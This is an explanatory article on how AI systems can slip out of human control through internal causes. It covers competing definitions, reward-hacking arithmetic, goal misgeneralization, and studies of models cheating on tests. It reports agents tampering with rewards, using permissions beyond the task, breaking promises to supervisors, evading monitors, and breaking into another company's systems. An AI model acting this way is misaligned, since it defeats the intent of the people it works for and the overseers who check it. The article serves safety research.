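# Loss of control of AI systems through internal causes

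## What loss of control from an internal cause means

In AI safety, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the possibility in the early decades of computing, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped prepare. The concern has returned with systems that write and run code, browse the web and operate other software with little supervision.

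Loss of control has an internal cause when an AI system acts outside its designers' intentions because of what it learned in training or how its behaviour develops while it runs. This differs from loss of control caused by an attacker who hijacks the system or a user who asks for something harmful. Internal causes are hard to identify because a system that pursues something unintended and a system that is merely confused can leave similar records.

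### How a model is trained and what an agent does

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which use very large sets of numbers called weights to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set up a procedure that adjusts the weights to improve the outputs, rather than writing the rules that the model follows. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. In post-training, developers refine the model for use. They may give it worked examples to imitate or use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and each attempt receives a score.

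That score is the reward. It may come from people who compare answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training then shifts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The model ends up with a policy π, a learned rule that gives a probability π(a | h) to each possible next action a, where h is everything the model has received and done so far in the task. Reinforcement learning searches for weights that maximize the expected reward, E[R].

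The designers' intention enters that calculation only through R. If R misses part of what they wanted, nothing else in the procedure supplies it. Even a perfect R does not settle which policy training produces, because many policies can earn the same reward in the situations that came up in training and then behave differently in other situations.

An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. Software around the model, called scaffolding, gives it the task. The model writes reasoning text, called its chain of thought, and then a request, such as to run a command or open a web page. The scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ability to act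 directly on their surroundings as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI.

Text from a web page enters the same input as the operator's order, so a stranger's words can steer the agent. Each action also changes the situation in which the agent picks its next one, so a small early deviation can grow over hundreds of steps even though the weights don't change.

### Definitions that disagree

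Loss of control has no agreed definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they differ on how intelligent a system has to be, whether people lose control or only oversight, and whether people can regain control. The last difference matters most because it determines whether anything that has happened so far could count as loss of control.

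Bengio and colleagues define loss of control narrowly, as scenarios in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". They distinguish these scenarios from present-day cases of unwanted AI behaviour. They focus on active loss of control, in which systems undermine the measures meant to restrain them, and largely set aside passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. The scenarios they describe are hypothetical. Some experts think them implausible, and others think they could end in human extinction.

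A strict definition suits emergency planners. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts one to reserve the term "loss of control" for catastrophic and existential risks, which call for a different kind of response. Its scheme is based on the distinction between recovery that is "extremely costly" and recovery that is "impossible". If recovery is impossible, the outcome lasts indefinitely, though it need not be extinction.

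*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is about as strict about recovery ("no clear path to regaining control"), but it covers many more ways of losing control. These include people passively ceding control, people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems, and AI slowly gaining influence over the economy, culture and government. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe a similar range of concerns, from a system that rapidly copies itself beyond its developer's control to gradual disempowerment. Analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology think the gradual route is more likely (*AI Loss of Control Risk*, 2026).

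The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary means for companies to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, defines the risk differently, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss does not have to be hard to reverse, though the chapter lists difficulty of reversal as one of six traits that can contribute to a risk being systemic. A model that nobody could shut down for a day, and that engineers then brought back under control at modest cost, would fit the Code's wording but not the strict definition. However, the chapter covers only risks that have a significant impact on the EU market.

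The loosest wording comes from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote. It covers a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, this includes a large share of software faults in AI products. Stix and colleagues warn that such vague wording invites false alarms and propose grading events by severity instead.

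The strict definitions have a practical drawback for studying causes. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a loss of control with no recovery is fully observable only after it has happened, when the knowledge may be of little use. Anyone who wants to learn how such failures start has to look at smaller ones that people managed to stop. The definition at the head of this section follows the Code in allowing for these smaller failures. It covers any period, however long, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system's behaviour.

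### Control as setting and achieving goals

All these definitions describe losing control without defining control itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition. It defines being in control as being able to set "plausibly attainable goals" that are not certain to be met anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, or a fair lottery, because no method of winning is reliable.

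Chin and colleagues give four conditions for control, drawing on cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback in machines and living things. The conditions concern whoever sets the goals (a person, a company or a whole society) and the means they use to reach those goals.

- The person or body must be able to set goals, and to replace them when they fail or stop making sense.
- There must be a working control loop: sensing what is going on, deciding what to do about it, intervening, and then sensing again.
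- The means must have requisite variety, a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby for enough capacity to deal with whatever the surroundings throw up. A heating system that is too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does one that reads the temperature once a year.
- The goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. A delivery company needs its drivers to aim at arriving on time. It does not need them to share its other ambitions, because a difference in goals matters only where the pursuit of one affects the other.

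A company might have an agent maintain its software. Managers set the agent's goal, and engineers read its logs, decide whether to step in, and can halt it. If the agent's policy serves an outcome the company did not want, the alignment condition fails first, and the others may follow. If the agent reports a skipped check as done, sensing fails because the engineers are misinformed. If it makes more changes in an hour than the engineers can review in a week, it exceeds their capacity, even if it works honestly.

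On this account, control comes in degrees and is relative to who is supposed to have it and at what level. For example, a shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep. The account also answers an objection that Chin and colleagues record from the literature, that people never had control over such systems and so cannot lose it. They hold that nobody has absolute control of anything, but that people can have more or less control, and can lose some and regain it.

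The drawback of this definition is its breadth. People can lose control in this sense without any AI gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control has therefore been possible for a long time and doesn't require anything close to superintelligence. Their list of misaligned systems includes an airline's chatbot that offered discounts against company policy. A concept that covers both that chatbot and the end of humanity doesn't help much in deciding what to worry about. It is more useful as a guide to where control can break down, and it can be combined with the narrower definition above.

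### Where an internal cause begins and ends

A cause is internal when no outsider altered the system or its inputs in order to cause the behaviour and no user asked for the harm. Both conditions concern people's intentions. They work well enough in clear cases, and some harder cases show how much they settle.

Suppose someone hides an instruction in a web page for any AI agent that reads it, and an agent follows it against its user's wishes. This is called prompt injection. Bengio and colleagues class it with deliberate attacks rather than unintended failures. The cause is also external under the definition, because an outsider altered the agent's input to get this result. The words "in order to" in the definition make that intent necessary. If the agent had instead come across an old manual for human administrators and followed a step that wiped a disk, the cause would be internal, because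 nobody would have planted anything.

Poisoned training data is harder to classify. An attacker adds examples to a training set so that the finished model will misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. By the time anyone uses the model, the fault is in its weights, but it still counts as an attack because "internal" refers to where a cause originated rather than where it is now. If the developers had accidentally gathered equally harmful examples from the internet, the cause would be internal, even if the two finished models behaved identically. An investigator may therefore need the history of the training data, as well as the model, to tell whether the cause was internal.

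Suppose that engineers mean to test an agent on a simulated network but accidentally connect it to a real one. The agent carries out its task and damages real machines. Nobody attacked the agent or asked for the damage, so both conditions hold. Yet it would be odd to attribute the damage to anything the agent had learned, since the same policy would have done what the engineers wanted on the simulated network. The two conditions exclude attack and misuse but not misconfiguration. To identify misconfiguration, we must also ask whether the behaviour would have been acceptable if the surroundings had been what the engineers believed them to be. If so, the fault lies in the configuration. But if the agent noted in its reasoning text that the machines held real customers' records and carried on, part of the cause also lies in the policy.

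An ambiguous order raises a similar problem. Suppose a manager tells an agent to clear out unused accounts, and the agent deletes those of staff who are on parental leave. Again there is no attacker, and the manager wanted no harm. We can learn little from one such event except that the order was unclear and the agent misread it. Seeing how the agent reads a hundred such orders would be more informative. An agent that reads some too broadly and others too narrowly is making errors, but one that keeps choosing whichever reading lets it finish soonest has a tendency of its own, which the unclear orders only revealed.

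Finally, an agent may itself break into someone else's system. This is an attack on the victim, but it can still count as loss of control from an internal cause, because the definition depends on what people did to the agent, and an agent can attack others without anyone having attacked or instructed it. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently on their own initiative, during a test that called for hacking but not for this break-in.

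### Why an internal cause rarely acts alone

What a system learned explains why it tends to act in a certain way, but the consequences depend on other factors. The severe scenarios that Bengio and colleagues describe would require three things: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. They divide the environment into criticality (how important the systems are that the AI touches), access (its channels to the world, such as an internet connection) and permissions (what it has authority to do). If a customer service chatbot and an agent that manages cloud servers had the same flaw in their policies, the chatbot would give some bad answers, while the agent could set up new computing resources for itself.

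Stix and colleagues draw almost the same distinctions and base their practical advice on them. They argue that too little is known about what goes on inside models to build on, whereas operators can already decide which tools an agent gets and what it may do with them. They therefore advise granting only the access that the task needs. They add that if AI systems ever have enough access to do very serious damage, either misalignment (a conflict between a system's goals and people's intentions) or what they call a pure malfunction could trigger it, so solving alignment would remove only one of the triggers.

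Huang and colleagues tried to measure how misaligned motive, harmful capability and the ability to evade monitoring combine. They scored 13 recent models on each factor, using 29 evaluation tasks, and multiplied the three scores. With multiplication, one low factor is enough to make the overall risk score low. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 give a product of 0.064, but an alarming average of about 0.57.

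They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases in which a harmful action was possible, and counted a failure only when a model completed the harmful objective and a monitoring model missed it. The combined score correlated strongly with the average failure rate across models (r = 0.84), and less strongly for individual pairs of model and scenario (r = 0.57). Capability alone did not explain the differences in failure rate. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally capable, but GPT-5.2 failed less often, and the difference was in evasion of monitoring.

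The result fits the view that the factors have to coincide, but it is weaker support than the first figure suggests. Huang and colleagues built each scenario from one motive, one capability and one form of evasion, and defined failure as requiring all three together, so some of the correlation comes from the study's design. Their third factor is also largely a trait of the model, so the study provides little evidence about permissions. The argument that permissions matter is simpler and needs no experiment, because an agent without the password to a database cannot delete it by any ordinary route.

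The size of the harm is therefore a poor guide to its cause. A minor mistake by an agent with broad permissions can take down a service, while a system with no tools may only annoy its users even if it has a persistent unintended aim.

### Deviation and ordinary inefficiency

Once attack, misuse and misconfiguration have been ruled out, the remaining possibilities are deviation and ordinary inefficiency. Deviation is behaviour that consistently serves an outcome the designers did not intend. Ordinary inefficiency is failure, delay or waste that comes from limited ability, noise, bugs or unclear instructions and serves no other outcome. Either can arise without an attacker or a user who wants harm, so showing that a cause is internal does not prove that the system is pursuing anything.

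The distinction has some basis in existing schemes. The European Commission lists misalignment with human intent and lack of reliable performance as separate tendencies of a model, and Bengio and colleagues discuss reliability and loss of control in different sections. Saying that an AI system pursues a goal does not require a view about machine consciousness. Chin and colleagues attribute goals to both companies and AI systems based on what they do.

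Suppose an agent is asked to speed up a program, rents twenty machines to do it, and leaves them running after it has finished. It may have lost track of them, its shutdown command may have failed, or its policy may favour holding on to computing power, which is useful for almost any later task. The bill is the same in each case, and the log may well be too, but the explanations imply different behaviour on other occasions. An agent that loses track of machines should forget useless ones about as often as useful ones, whereas an agent whose policy favours holding on to computing power should leave machines running mainly when it has something to gain from them.

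Repetition alone does not show that a behaviour is more than a bug, because bugs repeat too. A faulty shutdown command fails the same way every time, regardless of the result. It is more telling when an agent changes its actions as circumstances change and still reaches the same unintended outcome, for example by renting new machines after someone has switched off the old ones. But a failure to adapt does not show that the behaviour is a harmless error, because a model can learn a bad habit in training and repeat it as rigidly as any bug.

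## How training can reward actions nobody intended

Developers' intentions affect training only through the reward, so any gap between what they want and what they measure can shape what the model learns. For example, developers who want working software may score a model's code by the number of automated tests it passes. Working software usually passes, but some faulty software does too, and training strengthens the behavior that produced it just as readily.

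Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles hitting targets for points and never finished the race. Reward hacking can happen even when the training procedure works exactly as the developers set it up.

### How a shortcut takes over

The arithmetic is easiest to follow if a policy chooses among a few whole strategies rather than among single actions. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model uses strategy i on some type of task. Let Aᵢ be that strategy's advantage, which is its average reward minus the average reward of the policy as a whole. With a learning rate η, which sets the size of each step, one update is

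pᵢ(new) = pᵢ · exp(η·Aᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ · exp(η·Aⱼ)

The exponential gives more weight to strategies that score above average and less to those that score below it. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Real training adjusts billions of parameters based on a sample of attempts and follows this idealized rule only loosely, but it also pushes toward higher-scoring strategies.

Each update multiplies the odds of the shortcut against the intended method by exp(η × the difference in their average rewards), because the sum and the overall average cancel out when we compare just two strategies.

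Suppose an agent has to repair faulty programs and gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. An honest repair passes 40% of the time. Hardcoding the expected answers into the program passes 90% of the time, and the model initially does this in 1% of its attempts. The difference in average reward is 0.5, so with a learning rate of 1, each update multiplies the odds of hardcoding by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. The odds start at 1 to 99, are still slightly below even after nine updates, and reach about 1.5 to 1 after ten, when the model hardcodes the answers in 60% of its attempts.

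Rarity delays a shortcut less than one might expect, because the number of updates it needs to take over depends on the logarithm of its starting odds. A shortcut that starts at one attempt in a million would take over after 28 updates instead of ten. But training can only strengthen a shortcut that turns up among the model's attempts. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes this difficulty with small Qwen 3 models, which learned to hack coding tasks very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for hacks. A more capable model tries more things, so it is more likely to find a shortcut that training can then strengthen.

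### Tasks that only a shortcut can solve

When a task can be solved honestly, training can stop favoring the unintended action. If the agent's honest repairs improve until they also pass 90% of the time, the difference in reward disappears. The odds of the agent choosing the unintended action then stop growing but remain at the level they have reached.

The problem is worse when the task is broken, for example because the tests contradict the instructions or a file the agent needs is missing. Honest work then earns nothing, however good the model becomes, so it can never match the reward from a shortcut. While every attempt fails, all attempts earn the same reward and training doesn't change their probabilities. The first attempt to succeed will be a shortcut, and training then makes that shortcut more likely. If it still earns 0.9 on average, its odds grow by a factor of about 2.46 per update.

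| Updates | Attempts using the shortcut, working task (difference 0.5) | Attempts using the shortcut, broken task (difference 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 11% | 48% |
| 10 | 60% | 99% |
| 15 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Even a small share of broken tasks can make training favour the shortcut. Suppose honest work has become good enough to earn 0.95 on working tasks, while the shortcut earns 0.9. Training on those tasks alone would slowly eliminate the shortcut. But if one task in ten is broken and honest work earns nothing on it, honest work averages 0.855 over all tasks, while the shortcut still averages 0.9. A model that can't tell which tasks are broken will move back towards the shortcut, while one that can will learn to work honestly until it gets stuck and then look for a way round.

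Faulty tasks are common enough to matter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that training environments (tasks together with their tools and scoring) contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour if they allow cheating or if no model can solve them without it. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in its production mix. That figure includes misconfigured environments as well as hackable and broken ones, and Anthropic doesn't give separate figures. The company also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

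### What OpenAI found in its training runs

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought, actions and final outputs from earlier training and evaluation runs. Its technical report, published that August, describes several cases in which training had rewarded the wrong thing.

One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy of the library and check whether its own version gave the same outputs. The agent found a flaw in the setup that let it access the hidden copy, and it submitted an exact duplicate. The duplicate earned reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

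Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the interface it was given had no way to set the time. The task looked harmless, and nobody had meant it as a test of restraint. The agent explored its environment, found that it had much broader permissions on the machine than the task required, and used them to change the time. The model received reward in cases like this one too.

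OpenAI's review found that cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it was mundane, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Over part of one run, the agent also probed infrastructure outside the task more often. This probing was especially common when tools or internet access that the agent expected were missing or faulty. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but says the scale of training makes it hard to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended.

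The evaluation that led to the break-in shows what a model trained in this way does when it gets stuck. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed through a channel they had improvised, so an unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to come up as a solved one. The discussion was concentrated on tasks where honest work was unlikely to succeed, though some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. Agents that are stuck also work for longer, which gives them more time to stray from the task.

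OpenAI's findings depend largely on what the models wrote in their reasoning, so the review would have missed cheating that left no trace there. A rising rate also doesn't show by itself that reward caused the rise. Anthropic came closer to testing the cause when it trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real environments that models had already hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulated tests, the resulting model strongly pursued high scores, tampered with its own reward function and attacked simulated infrastructure to succeed at its task. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. Because Anthropic deliberately used many hackable environments, the experiment shows what reward hacking in training can cause but doesn't measure how much of it an ordinary training run causes. Some of the effects extended well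 beyond the tasks, and a separate body of research studies this kind of spread.

### When a clever shortcut is a cheat

A developer could try to remove the problem by giving cheats no reward, but that requires recognizing them. OpenAI notes that hidden efficiencies and shortcuts are often just what people want from an intelligent agent, which makes it difficult to separate cheats from wanted shortcuts during training.

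Whether an action is cheating can depend entirely on the purpose of the task. A mathematician who asks for a proof will usually be glad if the agent finds a published one. But if the mathematician is testing whether the agent can prove things by itself, opening that same proof is cheating. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests based on this distinction. In each test, the context makes clear that the user expects honest work, and a clue leads to an answer or other forbidden help. An agent that comes across the clue cheats only if it then goes after the forbidden material.

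Small changes in the wording of a task can affect whether an action counts as deviation. In one chess test, the original instructions asked the agent to beat the best chess programs available, which an agent could reasonably read as permission to use such a program itself. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence so that the task was to show chess ability against other players, and the cheating rate fell sharply. Some of the cheating recorded under the original instructions may have been a fair reading of an unclear order, which would make it ordinary inefficiency rather than deviation.

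Human judges don't always agree either. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for cheating among runs that had passed their tests. They counted a run as a violation only if the record showed a way to bypass the task, a knowing choice to use it, and a connection with the grade. Two of the researchers independently sorted 39 runs into legitimate passes, violations, and unearned passes that were not violations. They agreed on 31. Since specialists with a written definition differed on about a fifth of cases, an automatic reward seems unlikely to get every case right across millions of attempts.

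### How common reward hacking is

Current evidence suggests that reward hacking is common, but its rate varies widely by agent and task. Phan and colleagues tested nine agents on ten categories of task, from mathematical research to creative writing. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at an average rate of 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 cheated most, at 77.9%. The rate varied even more between tasks for one agent, Claude Fable 5.1, which cheated in 100% of the professional office tasks and 2% of the board games.

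Other tests from 2026 also found frequent cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and 57.1% of the judgements on final solutions were that the agent had hacked the reward. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead reviewed recorded runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked had tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for one of the five models, GPT-5.4, as 14.1%. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. Its starkest case again involved a task that someone had accidentally made impossible.

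The lower rates from AISI need not contradict the higher ones. Phan and colleagues plant an opportunity to cheat in nearly every test and make honest work hard, so they measure how often agents cheat when tempted. AISI's tests contain only the opportunities that happen to arise.

Telling agents not to cheat helps only somewhat. In *BAITBENCH*, a warning about valid methods lowered the cheating rate by about 6 percentage points. In the tests by Phan and colleagues, explicit reminders to work honestly reduced cheating more for some agents, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often after a reminder to submit its own work.

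The evidence is mixed on whether the problem is growing. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested older models and found rates of reward hacking between 0% and 13.9%. Phan and colleagues compared two earlier models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with newer ones on the same tasks. The earlier models found fewer of the planted clues, and cheated less often even when they had found one. AISI, by contrast, saw no clear relation between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal.

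Luo and colleagues found that violations rose and then fell steeply across successive models on one set of programming problems. The share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation went from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then down to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it went from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The test conditions differed between models, and a model that stops cheating may fail the task instead, which removes that task from the count. Luo and colleagues checked the Anthropic figures for this effect and found that Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67% on the tasks that both Fable models passed, so most of the fall was real.

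Some evidence suggests that newer models have improved more widely. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports on a tracker that the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward in 0.8% of its tests and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The tracker uses 25 scenarios, so it may leave many kinds of shortcut untested, even for a model with a very low rate.

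Much less is known about everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a collection of 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An automatic classifier labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking and 43.4% as overeagerness. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they can't be used to estimate how often either behaviour occurs, because there is no count of the occasions when nothing went wrong. They probably also understate reward hacking, because a hack that works looks to the user like a completed task.

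### Learned habit or pursuit of reward

None of these rates shows whether a model that hacks its reward is trying to get reward. The update rule doesn't show this either, because reward is only a number that training applies from outside the model, and the rule works the same way whether or not the model has any notion of being scored.

One view is that training leaves habits behind. The researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever led up to it, and that a model can earn a lot of reward without ever thinking about it. A coding model might have learned to skip difficult tests because attempts that skipped them scored well. The rival view is that some models have learned to work out what their grader, meaning whatever scores or checks their output, will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study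 from Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide what it does.

A model can hack its reward out of habit without being reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a reward-seeking model can behave impeccably if it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

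A habit and reward-seeking lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. For example, a company might use the program-repairing agent without scoring it. If the agent has only a habit, it will still write in the expected answers on jobs that resemble its training tasks, though it gains nothing by doing so, and will work normally on other jobs. If it is reward-seeking, its behaviour will depend on what it believes about being scored. If it expects a check of test results, it may look for ways of passing that it never used in training. If it expects a check of its honesty, it will be honest. If it concludes that nobody is checking, Højmark and colleagues argue, nothing keeps its behaviour in line with what its developers intended.

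The two views also differ on how well penalizing a particular shortcut would work. If the model uses the shortcut out of habit, the penalty should weaken that habit. But a reward-seeking model might learn only that this shortcut no longer earns reward in this setting.

To test for reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour followed. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents the grader prefers some feature f, for example double quotation marks in code, and a rival authority such as the user or OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

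grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the rival prefers f

The rival is included because a model trained on documents describing only the grader's preference might infer that users share it and adopt the feature to satisfy them. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, so they gave the copies no behaviour to imitate.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding completion,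 and 9% of the time when they described the grader as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

A fixed habit would not change with the model's beliefs like that. The 87% was also close to the late version's rate before it had read any of the documents, so it may already have been acting as if completion was what counted. In another test, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained in reward hacking had an average grader gap of 86 percentage points on one feature, compared with 33 for the original model. The documents did not mention the hacks it had learned, which suggests that it had learned something broader than those hacks. For a second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap grew only from 2 to 15 points.

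The evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The two views are also hard to tell apart, because someone who holds the habit view can answer that "find out what the grader wants and do it" is itself a very general habit. If so, they predict nearly the same behaviour and disagree only about how widely the tendency applies. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some kinds of situation and not in others.

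In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview, partly because the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model may have carried this habit over from tasks that did have a reviewer, or it may have guessed that something it couldn't see was scoring it.

The fall in cheating on programming problems is just as ambiguous. Phan and colleagues, like Luo and colleagues, found that GPT-6 Astra no longer looked up existing fixes in programming tasks. But in Phan and colleagues' tests, it cheated in 90% of the mathematical research tasks and all the tedious calculations. These results fit a model with a general tendency to look for shortcuts, of which OpenAI had trained away one, but they fit a model with several separate cheating habits, one of them removed, equally well.

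## How a system can learn a goal other than the intended one

Even if every faulty reward were repaired, a model might still learn a goal other than the intended one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red, so "go to doors" and "go to red things" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two goals would lead the agent to different places.

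More training on the same mazes doesn't help separate the intended goal from the unintended one. Suppose one policy heads for doors and another heads for red things, but both take the same actions in every training maze. Their average rewards are equal, so under the idealized update rule given earlier, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change, even as the agent gets better at finding its way.

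When two goals fit the training reward equally well, something other than reward must determine which one the system learns. This could be the random starting values of the weights or the network's inductive bias (the kinds of pattern it picks up most easily). *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal version of this point. If a training environment doesn't distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal in other environments.

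### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues add in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that the model must still be capable of achieving the intended goal there. Their definition concerns only behaviour, so the model need not represent a goal internally or want anything.

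An example from Shah and colleagues shows how learning an unintended goal differs from losing an ability. An agent in a simulated 3D world had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it could do by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which was a loss of ability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle. It collected one penalty after another, although its input included the penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

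Learning the wrong goal can be a bigger problem in a more capable system. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of the world and a learned sense of which outcomes are worth reaching. If the agent has learned to value the wrong outcomes, a more accurate model of the world only makes it better at reaching them.

Developers can usually tell a badly chosen reward from a misgeneralized goal by the agent's score. An agent that hacks its reward scores well on the reward its developers wrote, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on it. The behaviour alone can be misleading. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* that climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The reward was at fault, although the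 agent appeared to have mistaken a means for an end. The reward came from a learned model that rewarded the agent for reaching promising positions, and the agent could collect that reward repeatedly.

Sometimes the available records don't show whether a system learned the wrong goal from correct feedback or was rewarded for the wrong behavior. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Its training may have contained mostly innocent questions, for which the goals "give an informative answer" and "be helpful without doing harm" lead to the same answers. But OpenAI had told the people who rated answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded harmful answers. Someone would need to examine the ratings to determine which explanation is correct.

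### CoinRun and other early experiments

The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels, in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers put it in random places. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

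When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. Even the agent trained without any such levels picked up the coin somewhat more often than a policy that could not see it, so it had not learned to ignore the coin completely.

Langosco and colleagues then tried to find out what the agent had learned instead. The results fitted both "move right" and "go to the end wall", so they built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and went through it every time, which favours "move right". The agent also had a second component, called a critic, that estimated how much reward lay ahead and guided the policy's training. The critic gave its highest estimates for positions beside the wall. The policy and the critic had thus learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes it awkward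 to describe the agent as having a single goal.

In another experiment, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so gathering keys was nearly always worthwhile. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless.

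Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to calculate how likely it is that a failure is goal-directed. The method compares whether a recorded path better fits an agent pursuing some reward or a device following fixed rules. In a small grid, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a calculated probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a policy that got lost. The method would be useful for investigating incidents, but the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

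Shah and colleagues showed that an agent can pursue an unintended goal even if nobody changes its environment. They trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters in games of 25 steps, where monsters were nearly always present and collecting shields was useful. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The longer games gave it time to create this unfamiliar situation itself. Agents trained on games of 100 steps didn't have this problem.

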